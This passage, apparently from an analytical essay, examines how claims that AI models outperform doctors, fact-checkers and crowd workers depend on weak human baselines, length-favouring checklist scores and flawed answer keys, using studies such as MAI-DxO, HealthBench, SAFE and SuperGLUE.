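The second column seems to show that search was worth 11 percentage points, but the first row combines both groups of doctors, and the search group did better from the start. In that group, 37 lists gained the correct diagnosis after searching and 12 lost it. The net gain was

(37 − 12) / 302 ≈ 8 points.

In the AMIE group, 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 11 lost it, a net gain of about 21 points. The search tools themselves may have added less than 8 points, because the doctors also spent another seven minutes on the case, and no group took a second look without help.

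These doctors were free to use Google, which they did for 30% of their searches, and many of the cases had been in print for years. Yet after searching, more than half of their lists still lacked the correct diagnosis. Open search did not reliably lead doctors to the published answers, which weakens Microsoft's main reason for banning it. But the doctors may not have tried very hard to find those answers, since Google's contractors paid them market rates with no bonus for accuracy.

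The percentages are not directly comparable with Microsoft's. McDuff's doctors received the case history all at once, with its images and tables, and could list up to ten diseases. Microsoft's physicians had to work out which facts to ask for and could name only one disease, although the judge accepted slightly incomplete answers. The closest match is the column for first place, where the doctors' rate with search was about 1.5 times their rate without it. If tools had raised the score of Microsoft's physicians by the same factor, it would have been about 30% instead of 19.9%.

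Microsoft has since tested doctors with and without reference tools. In October 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study, in which MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that generalists scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet search.

Tools raised the doctors' score by 14 points and cut the system's lead from 61 points to 47. The ratio of the system's score to the doctors' fell more sharply, from 3.8 to 2.3. The headline claim fell accordingly, from four times as accurate in 2025 to "more than twice as accurate" in the news report by Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

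The ban on tools exaggerated the gap, as critics said, but it explains less than a quarter of it. That share may be even smaller if any of the doctors came across the published cases. The other main objection still applies. 박 cites the technology site TechCrunch, which pointed out that specialists or teams handle such difficult diagnoses in real hospitals.

### Doctors with their usual resources on less exotic cases

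A trial at three American medical centres avoided several of these problems. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors could use their usual references, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The cases came from an unpublished collection based on real patients, so neither a search nor a model's training data could reveal the answers. Goh and colleagues chose six, leaving out simplistic cases and extremely rare diseases.

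The doctors with only their usual resources scored a median of 74% of the available points, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These figures are scores on a grid, not rates of correct diagnosis. The doctors had to fill in three possible diseases, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, and they got no points for an empty box. A model can fill in every box in seconds, whereas the doctors had an hour for up to six cases and spent about nine minutes on each. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from filling in the grid more completely, although Goh and colleagues did tell the doctors to prioritize quality over finishing. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's prompt over several attempts.

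The doctors were less experienced than those in Microsoft's study. Nearly half were residents (doctors still training in their specialty), and the median time in practice was three years. The residents could earn $100 and the fully qualified doctors up to $200. GPT-4 scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors with their usual resources, but the size of this lead is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2 to 30) because there were only six cases and three runs of GPT-4.

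Access to GPT-4 helped doctors surprisingly little, given how well GPT-4 did alone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, notes that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors sticking to their first impression. McDuff's doctors gained much more from AMIE, perhaps because their cases were harder and they had more to learn from it. In both studies, doctors with a model's help still scored below the model alone. Researchers therefore have to measure "doctors with AI" as a separate baseline, because they can't work it out from the scores of doctors alone and the model alone.

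### Patients from a real emergency department

To find out how much of the gap comes from choosing puzzling cases, researchers need to test doctors and models on ordinary patients. One of the six experiments in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) came close to doing this.

The other five experiments tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, on written cases. Brodeur and colleagues describe a baseline of hundreds of physicians, but they took most of those scores from earlier studies, including Goh's, so these are frozen baselines. On Goh's six cases, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, but its lead of about 20 points over the doctors with their usual resources was just short of statistical significance. Its lead was larger on five cases about treatment decisions, where it scored 89% and doctors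 with their usual resources scored 34%.

The emergency experiment used new human data and the full o1 model. The methods are clearest in the preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The researchers randomly chose 80 patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

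Two qualified specialists in internal medicine and o1 each gave a second opinion on every patient at three stages, using only the written record. At triage, the record held little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, with a nurse's note. The second stage added the emergency doctor's findings and the lab and imaging reports, and the third added the notes that doctors wrote on admission. Each could list up to five diagnoses per stage.

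Two other internists, both among the study's authors, had read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to establish the final diagnosis. They then rated the lists without knowing who had written them. A language model was used to spell out abbreviations, and software put all the lists into the same format, to hide their source. The blinding worked much better than in Shemtob's study of patient summaries. One rater answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

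The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| | Triage | After the emergency doctor's examination | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better physician about 42. By admission, its lead over that physician had shrunk to two patients, while the two physicians differed by seven. A baseline of only two people therefore depends heavily on which two the researchers recruit.

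The lead is much smaller than on the NEJM puzzles, as we would expect if choosing hard cases had inflated the gap there. We can't tell from these two results how much the choice of cases mattered, because a list of five diagnoses is easier to get right than a single answer, and the Boston study didn't require anyone to decide which tests to order.

The written record also contained some of the answer, because it included the treating doctors' reasoning from the second stage on, and their assessment and plan on admission. The two physicians and o1 were therefore partly evaluating the treating doctors' diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues did not score the treating doctors, who had examined the patients and would have been the most natural baseline.

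The two physicians were also not specialists in emergency medicine, whose main job at this stage is to decide how urgently a patient needs care and where to send them. Brodeur and colleagues make this point themselves, as does Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Carneiro objects to a press release's claim that the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions", because the task was to suggest diagnoses from text. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that an average over 76 patients at one elite hospital does not show which kinds of patient the model fails on.

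The sample also limits what the study can show about false alarms, although less than in Microsoft's test. Patients were chosen at random, but only from those ill enough to stay in hospital, so the sample excluded people whom the emergency doctors sent home with a harmless complaint.

The preprint had the word "superhuman" in its title, but the published version does not. The preprint concluded that language models show superhuman performance in general medical diagnosis, while the *Science* version says that they have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". The evidence supports this later claim, which is about tests, much better.

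Microsoft's 2026 paper also includes emergency patients. According to 박, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly and physicians 47%. Brodeur and colleagues found a smaller gap at every stage. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report, describes the panel method's gains as limited in emergencies, so much of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians may come from the underlying model.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study in the hospital that will compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors, who can examine their patients, look things up and call a specialist. If the study also follows patients who turn out to have nothing serious, it could provide the false-alarm rates missing from the earlier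 tests.

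## Answers to health questions: forum volunteers and recruited physicians

Most people with a medical worry describe it in a message, without a case file. A good answer may have to explain, reassure and tell them where to seek care, as well as suggest a cause. The best-known comparison of doctors and a chatbot on this task took its human answers from Reddit, where doctors reply to strangers for free.

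For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly drew 195 questions posted in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a forum whose moderators verify doctors' credentials. They kept the doctor's first reply to each question, then put the same question to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Three health professionals read each pair of answers without being told which was which, chose the better one, and rated both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

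| | Forum doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as the better answer | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Average quality (1–5) | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Quality good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Quality less than acceptable | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |

The patients' questions averaged 180 words, so the typical doctor wrote far less than the person asking for help.

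These ratings provide little evidence about epistemic failures. The raters, who all co-authored the study, did not check separately for false or invented statements, which counted only as part of "quality". They also did not always prefer the answer they scored higher for quality. On a question about a head injury, they gave a doctor's plain list of warning signs a higher quality score than ChatGPT's answer (4.67 against 4.33), but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's.

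### Volunteers in place of the patient's own doctor

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* collected objections on the day the study appeared. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said doctors may give very different advice in real care than on a forum. James Davenport of the University of Bath said the doctors knew their replies were public and, in the published examples, did not try to show empathy, whereas OpenAI designed ChatGPT for private conversation. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) suggested the results would have been more comparable if the researchers had told ChatGPT to write like a Reddit user.

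Forum volunteers also have little reason to write longer answers, since they are unpaid and the person asking can still go to a clinic. A doctor answering a known patient is responsible for what happens next and can use the patient's history. That doctor's message might be just as short, but for a better reason, since "restart the cream from last time" is a complete answer if both people know which cream.

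Nello Cristianini, also at Bath, thought the comparison was fair within its narrow scope because the doctors and ChatGPT had the same text and no other information about the patient. The volunteers are the right baseline for someone choosing between r/AskDocs and a chatbot, but a poor one for a health service deciding who should answer its patients' messages.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They used a public forum because privacy rules prevented them from putting hospital messages into ChatGPT, and removing identifying details might have changed the questions. They propose that chatbots draft replies for clinicians to edit rather than replace them. Their main defence on length is that raters still preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of comparisons with the longer half of the doctors' replies and 62.0% of those with the longest quarter.

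This check is weaker than it sounds, because the longest quarter starts at only 62 words. The average over all replies was 52 words, so the averages of the four quarters add up to about 208. The second and third quarters must each average at least 17 words, the published lower quartile, which leaves at most

208 − 17 − 17 = 174

words for the longest. Even these replies were therefore shorter on average than ChatGPT's, and its lead shrank steadily as the doctors' replies grew. Longer replies may also come from doctors who tried harder, so the check cannot separate length from effort.

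### Answers of similar length

In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) tried to control for length. They gave three chatbots 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told them to keep their answers to 125 words, the average length of the doctors' replies. Cancer specialists then rated accuracy and completeness separately.

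| Average rating (1–5) | Forum doctors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 |
| Completeness | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.53 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 |
| Average length | 125 words | 136 words | 140 words |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still scored clearly higher than the doctors in empathy, and they had a smaller lead in completeness. GPT-3.5, the model that Ayers and colleagues had tested, did not score significantly higher than the doctors in accuracy. A third chatbot, Claude, also scored higher than the doctors, but it kept exceeding the word limit and averaged 198 words. Even when average lengths match, the paired replies can differ in length, and the doctors' replies varied much more in length than GPT-4's.

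Length explains even less in a 2026 study of questions about tracheostomies (surgical openings in the windpipe), *Evaluating the quality of expert‐trained generative artificial intelligence when answering tracheostomy‐related questions*. Experts' answers averaged 33 words and ChatGPT-4.0's averaged 34, but ChatGPT scored higher on a checklist for patient information, 11.4 against 8.9. The researchers found no incorrect answers from either, so the experts probably lost points for omissions or wording.

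The ranking reversed when the doctors were answering as part of their job. Hannover Medical School runs a service that advises clinicians about drugs. Its doctors and pharmacists draft each answer, and a senior physician must approve it. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared the service's answers to 70 consecutive questions it received in 2023 with answers from GPT-3.5. All three blinded raters preferred the service's answers, although these were shorter, with a median of 77 words against 186. The raters found factual errors three to eight times as often in GPT-3.5's answers.

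GPT-3.5 beat the Reddit volunteers but lost badly to this service, and the doctors' working conditions may not explain the whole reversal. The Hannover questions came from professionals, nearly all concerned a particular patient, and many involved drug interactions. GPT-3.5 also received them in the original German, with medical abbreviations unexplained. Whatever the cause, a preference for long answers did not keep GPT-3.5 ahead when its answers were wrong and the raters noticed.

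### How a checklist becomes a score

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses checklists instead of overall impressions to grade answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that needs an answer. Doctors also wrote the grading criteria. TechRound puts the total at 48,562, or about ten per conversation.

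Each criterion carries up to ten points, or a penalty if it describes something harmful. *HealthBench*, UK Government BEIS's guide to running the test, includes a conversation about insulin in which an answer earns five points for explaining why the patient needs the drug. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points and penalties divided by the maximum possible points. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

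One of Ayers's published examples shows how such a checklist scores short and long answers. A patient described blood after wiping, painful swelling and a bad smell. In a 17-word reply, the doctor said it "could be an infected pilonidal cyst" (an infected pocket in the skin near the tailbone) and advised seeing a family doctor or going to urgent care. ChatGPT wrote about 245 words on haemorrhoids, fissures, infections and other causes. It didn't mention a pilonidal cyst, though it placed the symptoms "around the tailbone". The criteria and points below are invented for illustration.

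| Criterion | Points | Forum doctor | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a pilonidal cyst as a possible cause | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to see a doctor | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lists other possible causes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explains what the doctor may do | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests ways to ease the pain meanwhile | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists signs of an emergency, such as a high fever | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a clearly false statement | −8 | 0 | 0 |
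| **Total out of 29** | | **14 (48%)** | **17 (59%)** |

ChatGPT scores higher on completeness even though it misses what may well be the right diagnosis. If the cyst were worth ten points instead of seven, the two answers would tie at 17 out of 32. The real raters also favoured ChatGPT, by two to one, and rated its quality 4 and the doctor's 3.

Neither answer contains an obviously false statement, but they would suit different patients. The doctor's reply helps someone who mainly wants to know what this might be and where to go, but it doesn't explain how soon to go or what would make the problem urgent. ChatGPT's answer explains more, but it mentions anal cancer to someone who is already worried, and its advice to avoid straining suits haemorrhoids better than a cyst. The checklist has no penalty for mentioning cancer or for the advice about straining.

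Raters can also miss false statements in an answer they otherwise like. Another patient asked about a hard lump under the skin of the penis. The doctor wrote that there were "no glands in the area", apparently meaning lymph nodes, while ChatGPT suggested that the lump might be a swollen lymph node. The doctor seems to be right, since the nearest lymph nodes are in the groin. The doctor also gave more practical advice, to skip the emergency department over the weekend and see a urologist directly if the patient's insurance allowed it. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer and gave it 5 out of 5 for quality.

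### Points for length

Under a checklist, an extra sentence often pays. Suppose it has a 10% chance of meeting another five-point criterion and a 2% chance of triggering an eight-point penalty. On average it adds

0.10 × 5 − 0.02 × 8 = 0.34

points. The writer does better by including it, even if most readers would rather stop there. A doctor who has never seen the checklist, and who tells patients only what they need for now, will lose points steadily.

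Answer length can affect scores a lot. The South Korean company NAVER trained a medical model partly by rewarding it for meeting checklist criteria. According to its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the model scores 41.87 without extended reasoning on HealthBench Hard, a set of especially difficult conversations. Adjusting for length lowers this to 25.25. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test, the same adjustment lowers the model's score from 50.20 to 43.10. Some of the extra text presumably helped readers, so padding doesn't explain all the lost points, but it's hard to trust a comparison of unadjusted scores between chatbots and terse doctors.

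### Doctors who edited the model's answers

The physicians in OpenAI's HealthBench were recruited for the test, unlike the Reddit volunteers. Some wrote answers without AI, and these scored lowest. Others started with answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models and improved them. When the physicians started with answers from the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1, their edits no longer raised the score.

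In between, the models' scores on the whole test had risen from 0.32 for GPT-4o, as of August 2024, to 0.60 for o3. A stronger draft leaves a doctor less to add. The score may also miss some of the benefit of editing. A doctor who corrects one dangerous dose and deletes three marginally useful paragraphs could produce a better answer that earns fewer points.

Doctors' edits still helped in a 2026 study of written explanations about end-of-life care. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, raters scored chatbot drafts revised by doctors higher than explanations written by either doctors or the chatbot alone. The revised drafts scored 1.1 points out of 5 higher than the doctors' own explanations for empathy, but only 0.3 higher for medical validity. So doctors may still be able to improve a model's answer, depending on the model,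 the subject and the scoring method.

OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to health questions. The physicians who wrote from scratch were therefore doing an unfamiliar task, and their low score doesn't measure how well they treat patients.

### More time, web access and their own specialty

OpenAI gave doctors better conditions for HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, which uses 525 questions of the kind clinicians ask at work. According to the company's description, quoted by TechTarget, physicians answered questions in their own specialty with "unbounded time and web access". They did not face the ban on references that had weakened Microsoft's first diagnostic comparison.

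The best model still led, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The doctors scored level with Gemini and above Grok, so the result doesn't support a general claim that AI models now answer better than doctors. GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points higher than the doctors by itself and 15 points higher in a product with a search tool for medical literature. The 15-point gap is relevant to a clinic that would buy that product, but someone who uses GPT-5.4 by itself should expect the smaller gap.

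The choice of questions probably favoured the doctors. About a third came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Microsoft's set of published cases had the opposite bias. On the other hand, OpenAI designed the test and sells the winning product.

Answer length should matter less here than in the first HealthBench because the scoring adjusts for it. *InclusionMed* (2026), another medical benchmark, adopted the same adjustment because length can influence automatic grading. Newer models have also increased their lead over the doctors. In NAVER's length-adjusted results from November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.08 and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.76, compared with the doctors' 43.7 in April, though NAVER may not have run the test exactly as OpenAI did.

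In a second comparison, reported in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI answered representative health questions from ordinary conversations. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers by doctors and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the doctors on every criterion, including accuracy. It also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed information less often than the doctors did. The announcement doesn't mention blinding or any control for length, so a preference for longer answers could account for part of the model's lead.

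These are much better baselines than Reddit replies, and the leading models still beat them. Researchers continue to use the forum, however. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, a study from October 2026, compared replies by Reddit doctors with answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nine of ten categories, at least 45% of the ratings of the doctors' replies were negative. A large lead over such a weak baseline is little evidence of how the models compare with doctors at work.

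### What doctors don't know and what they don't write

Most of the Reddit volunteers' deficit seems to come from effort and incentive. In a later study, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, raters again preferred the chatbot's answers. The researchers coded the texts and found the doctors' replies more hurried, with less explanation and less acknowledgement of the patient's feelings. Doctors could acknowledge those feelings without more medical knowledge.

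The recruited doctors show a similar pattern on some tests. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, the chatbot's answers were about as accurate as the urologists' but more complete and more empathetic. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to 200 questions about weight-loss surgery. They rated the doctors' answers 1.1 points lower (out of 5) than the AI answers for completeness, but only 0.2 lower for clarity. The doctors' completeness ratings rose from 3.3 on easy questions to 3.6 on harder ones. This is more likely because they answered easy questions quickly than because they lacked knowledge, which should have lowered their ratings on harder questions.

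GPT-3.5's factual errors on the Hannover drug questions are better evidence of a gap in knowledge, or at least in the ability to apply it, because it was under no time pressure and wrote at length. The suggestion of a lymph node where there are none is also better evidence of such a gap.

The missed warning signs in OpenAI's 2026 comparison are harder to classify. A specialist with unlimited time and internet access could have looked them up, but may have had no reason to, particularly if a short answer earned the same fee. Some doctors may not have known the sign, and others may have forgotten it or thought it too unlikely to mention. To separate these cases, researchers could follow up by asking each doctor whether, say, a fever would change the advice. A doctor who says yes knew about the danger but left it out, which a template or reminder might be enough to fix, while a doctor who says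 no has a gap in knowledge. None of these comparisons seems to have included such a question.

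## Fact-checking: claims of superhuman accuracy against crowd workers

In the medical comparisons, people usually judged the answers. Judging is also a task that models can do, and in 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their system checked facts better than people did. Their paper, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks long answers written by language models. As VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* describes it, SAFE has three steps:

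1. A language model splits the answer into single facts.
2. For each fact, it sends queries to Google Search.
3. It decides whether the search results support the fact.

The first step, splitting a response into individual facts, takes some judgment. *FActScore* (2023), which describes a similar method, gives the example of a sentence saying that the performer Ylona Garcia "has since appeared in various TV shows such as ASAP". A model split this into several facts, including that Garcia has appeared in various TV shows, that she has appeared in ASAP, and that ASAP is a TV show. When human experts reviewed such splits, they divided facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

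The DeepMind researchers found that SAFE's labels matched human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the human labellers. The researchers concluded that "LLM agents can achieve superhuman rating performance".

### Agreement, win rate and accuracy

The 72% figure uses the human labels as the reference standard, so every disagreement counts as an error by SAFE, even when SAFE is right and the human label is wrong.

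To test whether SAFE was more accurate than the crowd workers, the researchers needed a standard other than the workers' own labels. Someone therefore had to decide afresh which side was right in each of 100 disagreements. SAFE was judged right in 76% of them, but this figure covers only disputed facts, and SAFE's accuracy on all the facts could be much higher or somewhat lower.

Suppose that exactly one side is right in every disagreement, and let *a* be the share of the agreed labels that are correct. SAFE's overall accuracy is then

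0.72*a* + 0.28 × 0.76 = 0.72*a* + 0.213

and the people's is

0.72*a* + 0.28 × 0.24 = 0.72*a* + 0.067.

SAFE leads the crowd workers by about 15 percentage points, regardless of what share of the labels they agree on is correct. If all of those labels are correct, SAFE is right about 93% of the facts and the workers about 79%. If only three in four are correct, the figures fall to 75% and 61%. Agreed labels can easily be wrong, since a person and a model may both rely on the same mistaken web page, and we can't measure how often that happens by checking only disagreements.

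SAFE's lead depends on how often it disagrees with the crowd workers. Had they disagreed on only 2% of the facts, the same win rate would have given SAFE a lead of one point. Because the win rate comes from a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 84%, which would make SAFE's lead 10 to 19 points.

This is still decent evidence that SAFE was more accurate than these particular labellers, provided the judges of the disagreements were reliable. VentureBeat does not say who the judges were or whether they knew which label was SAFE's. If they saw SAFE's search results next to a human label with no evidence, they may have favoured SAFE's label because it came with evidence.

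### Better than which people?

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected to the word "superhuman". He wrote on Twitter that it seemed to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and that using it this way was like calling 1985 chess software superhuman. A longer quotation in ForkLog shows that Marcus was partly guessing, because he couldn't find out much about the human labellers on a quick read.

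The objection to "superhuman" holds however much the labellers were paid, because the word suggests that a system beats the best people at a task, and beating crowd workers doesn't show that. But crowd workers are the realistic alternative for a laboratory that has to label thousands of facts, so a system that makes fewer mistakes at a twentieth of the cost is useful even if a good newspaper fact-checker would easily beat it.

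Better pay doesn't by itself turn labelling into professional fact-checking. *FActScore* recruited freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, gave them a two-hour qualification test and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) paid three freelancers with fact-checking experience $2 per paragraph. Each paragraph took them three to five minutes, so they earned $24 to $40 an hour. But the average paragraph contained 21 facts, so they spent only about 9 to 14 seconds on each fact. Any two of them gave the same label 74% to 85% of the time, depending on which model had written the text. SAFE's 72% agreement with its human labellers is only slightly below that range, though the texts and labels may not be comparable.

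More careful checking costs far more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked each claim in answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. This cost about $7.50 per claim, compared with about 10 cents per fact for the freelancers. Even if the $7.50 covers all three annotators, each judgement cost about 25 times as much as a freelancer's.

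The sources that labellers are allowed to use also affect the comparison. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that the annotators for FActScore checked each fact against English Wikipedia. As with the news summaries, a true fact missing from the source counts as unsupported. If a system finds that fact elsewhere on the web, a judge who also searches the web will record a human error.

### Human scores on SQuAD and SuperGLUE

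AI researchers had made similar claims about reading tests for years. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, by Simone Tedeschi and colleagues, examines how researchers obtained the human scores for the best-known tests of natural language understanding (NLU).

SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with each answer copied word for word from the paragraph. The first version, from 2016, included at least three crowd workers' answers to each question. It treated one as the "human" answer and scored that answer against the rest, so crowd workers again supplied both the standard and the baseline. If one worker marks "1912" and the others mark "in 1912", a strict comparison counts the first worker as wrong, although everyone has understood the paragraph.

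The workers earned $9 an hour and were told to select the shortest possible answer and to complete five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds per question. The best systems eventually beat them by 8.3 points. The second version, in 2018, added questions that the paragraph does not answer. Workers had a minute per question and earned $10.50 an hour, and the human score used a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. The best systems led by 4.1 points on this version. The better conditions may partly explain the smaller lead, but the questions had also changed.

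SuperGLUE combines ten language tasks, and its human scores come from very different groups. For one task, 2,257 crowd workers answered questions for $3.60 an hour. For six others, workers were paid $23.75 an hour and first practised on 30 examples per task. Only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. Another task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its annotators were not dictionary writers and received no definitions of the possible meanings.

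On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 out of 3,245. They got 89.0% right, while the best of the five leading systems got 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about plus or minus 6 points, so the systems' lead could be due to which questions the people were given.

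### When the answer key is wrong

Mistakes in the answer key lower the score of anyone who reads correctly. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer in the key is yes. In another SuperGLUE task, the question is how old an art collector was when he died. His age in the text is 81, but the key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" and rejects "81".

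If 5 answers in a key of 100 are wrong, a perfect reader scores 95%. A system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can do better by learning the labellers' habits, including their recurring errors. In one SuperGLUE task, test-takers decide whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. When the speaker in the text says "I don't think they should abolish it" and the statement is "they should abolish it", the key's answer is "contradicts". Tedeschi and colleagues object that not thinking something is true doesn't make it false. A system can learn to answer "contradicts" whenever it sees "I don't think", while a careful person may choose "neither" and lose the point.

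Nangia and Bowman tried to measure how much unclear questions lower people's scores on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When they kept only the questions on which five annotators all agreed, the gap between people and systems widened by more than 3 points on average. This probably overstates the effect of unclear questions, because selecting questions that people agree on also favours people. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on the unanimous questions than on the full set. That would be odd if the systems had learned only the intended task, since these questions should be the clearest.

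Tedeschi and colleagues also asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen six of the word-meaning questions. One question paired "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" with "A dedicated line". According to the answer key, "line" has the same meaning in both, but 14 of the 25 disagreed. The majority disagreed with the key on three of the six questions, so a human baseline using their majority vote would have been 50%, no better than guessing. Six questions are too few to tell how common such cases are, but these people worked with language technology and had no obvious reason to rush.

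Tedeschi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no real evidence that models had superhuman language understanding, or that people were still better. Today's models are much stronger, but the old human scores are still flawed, so a new record on these tests is weak evidence of how models compare with careful readers.

### Professional verdicts as the answer key

Testing models against professional fact-checkers would answer Marcus's objection, but many recent studies use the professionals' verdicts only as the correct answers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdict on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they did not have enough information.

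DeVerna and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. For each of the six verdicts, this measure combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when PolitiFact did. The final score is the average over the six verdicts, and a perfect score is 1. Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models.

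When the models also received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the right article was among the six retrieved. This condition therefore mostly tested whether a model could find a published verdict and copy it. That may be enough for a reader checking an old rumour, but the score is weak evidence of how well models check claims that nobody has checked yet.

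Another professional fact-checker would also score below 1, perhaps well below, because answering "False" where PolitiFact wrote "Pants on Fire" counts as a miss. DeVerna and colleagues did not test any professional fact-checkers, so the models' low scores have no human baseline.

The choice of claims also matters. Professional fact-checkers concentrate on falsehoods, and only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are "True" or "Mostly True", according to figures quoted in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Wack and Warren studied posts on X (formerly Twitter) that users had asked Grok, the site's AI assistant, to verify. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Grok's verdicts are not a reliable standard, but a second AI system agreed with about four in five of them in a sample. A checker that called every claim false would score well on a true-or-false test made from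 PolitiFact's archive, but would be wrong about roughly half of the posts that X users ask about. Macro F1 would give such a checker a lower score because it weights each verdict category equally.

Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking organization Full Fact have questioned Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing their own articles on the same claims, so that the models cannot copy the articles. The chatbots made multiple errors, such as saying that pictures from elsewhere showed Iran or Israel and calling a fake council poster official. Full Fact's own verdicts are again the standard, so the exercise cannot reveal Full Fact's mistakes.

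### How often professionals agree with one another

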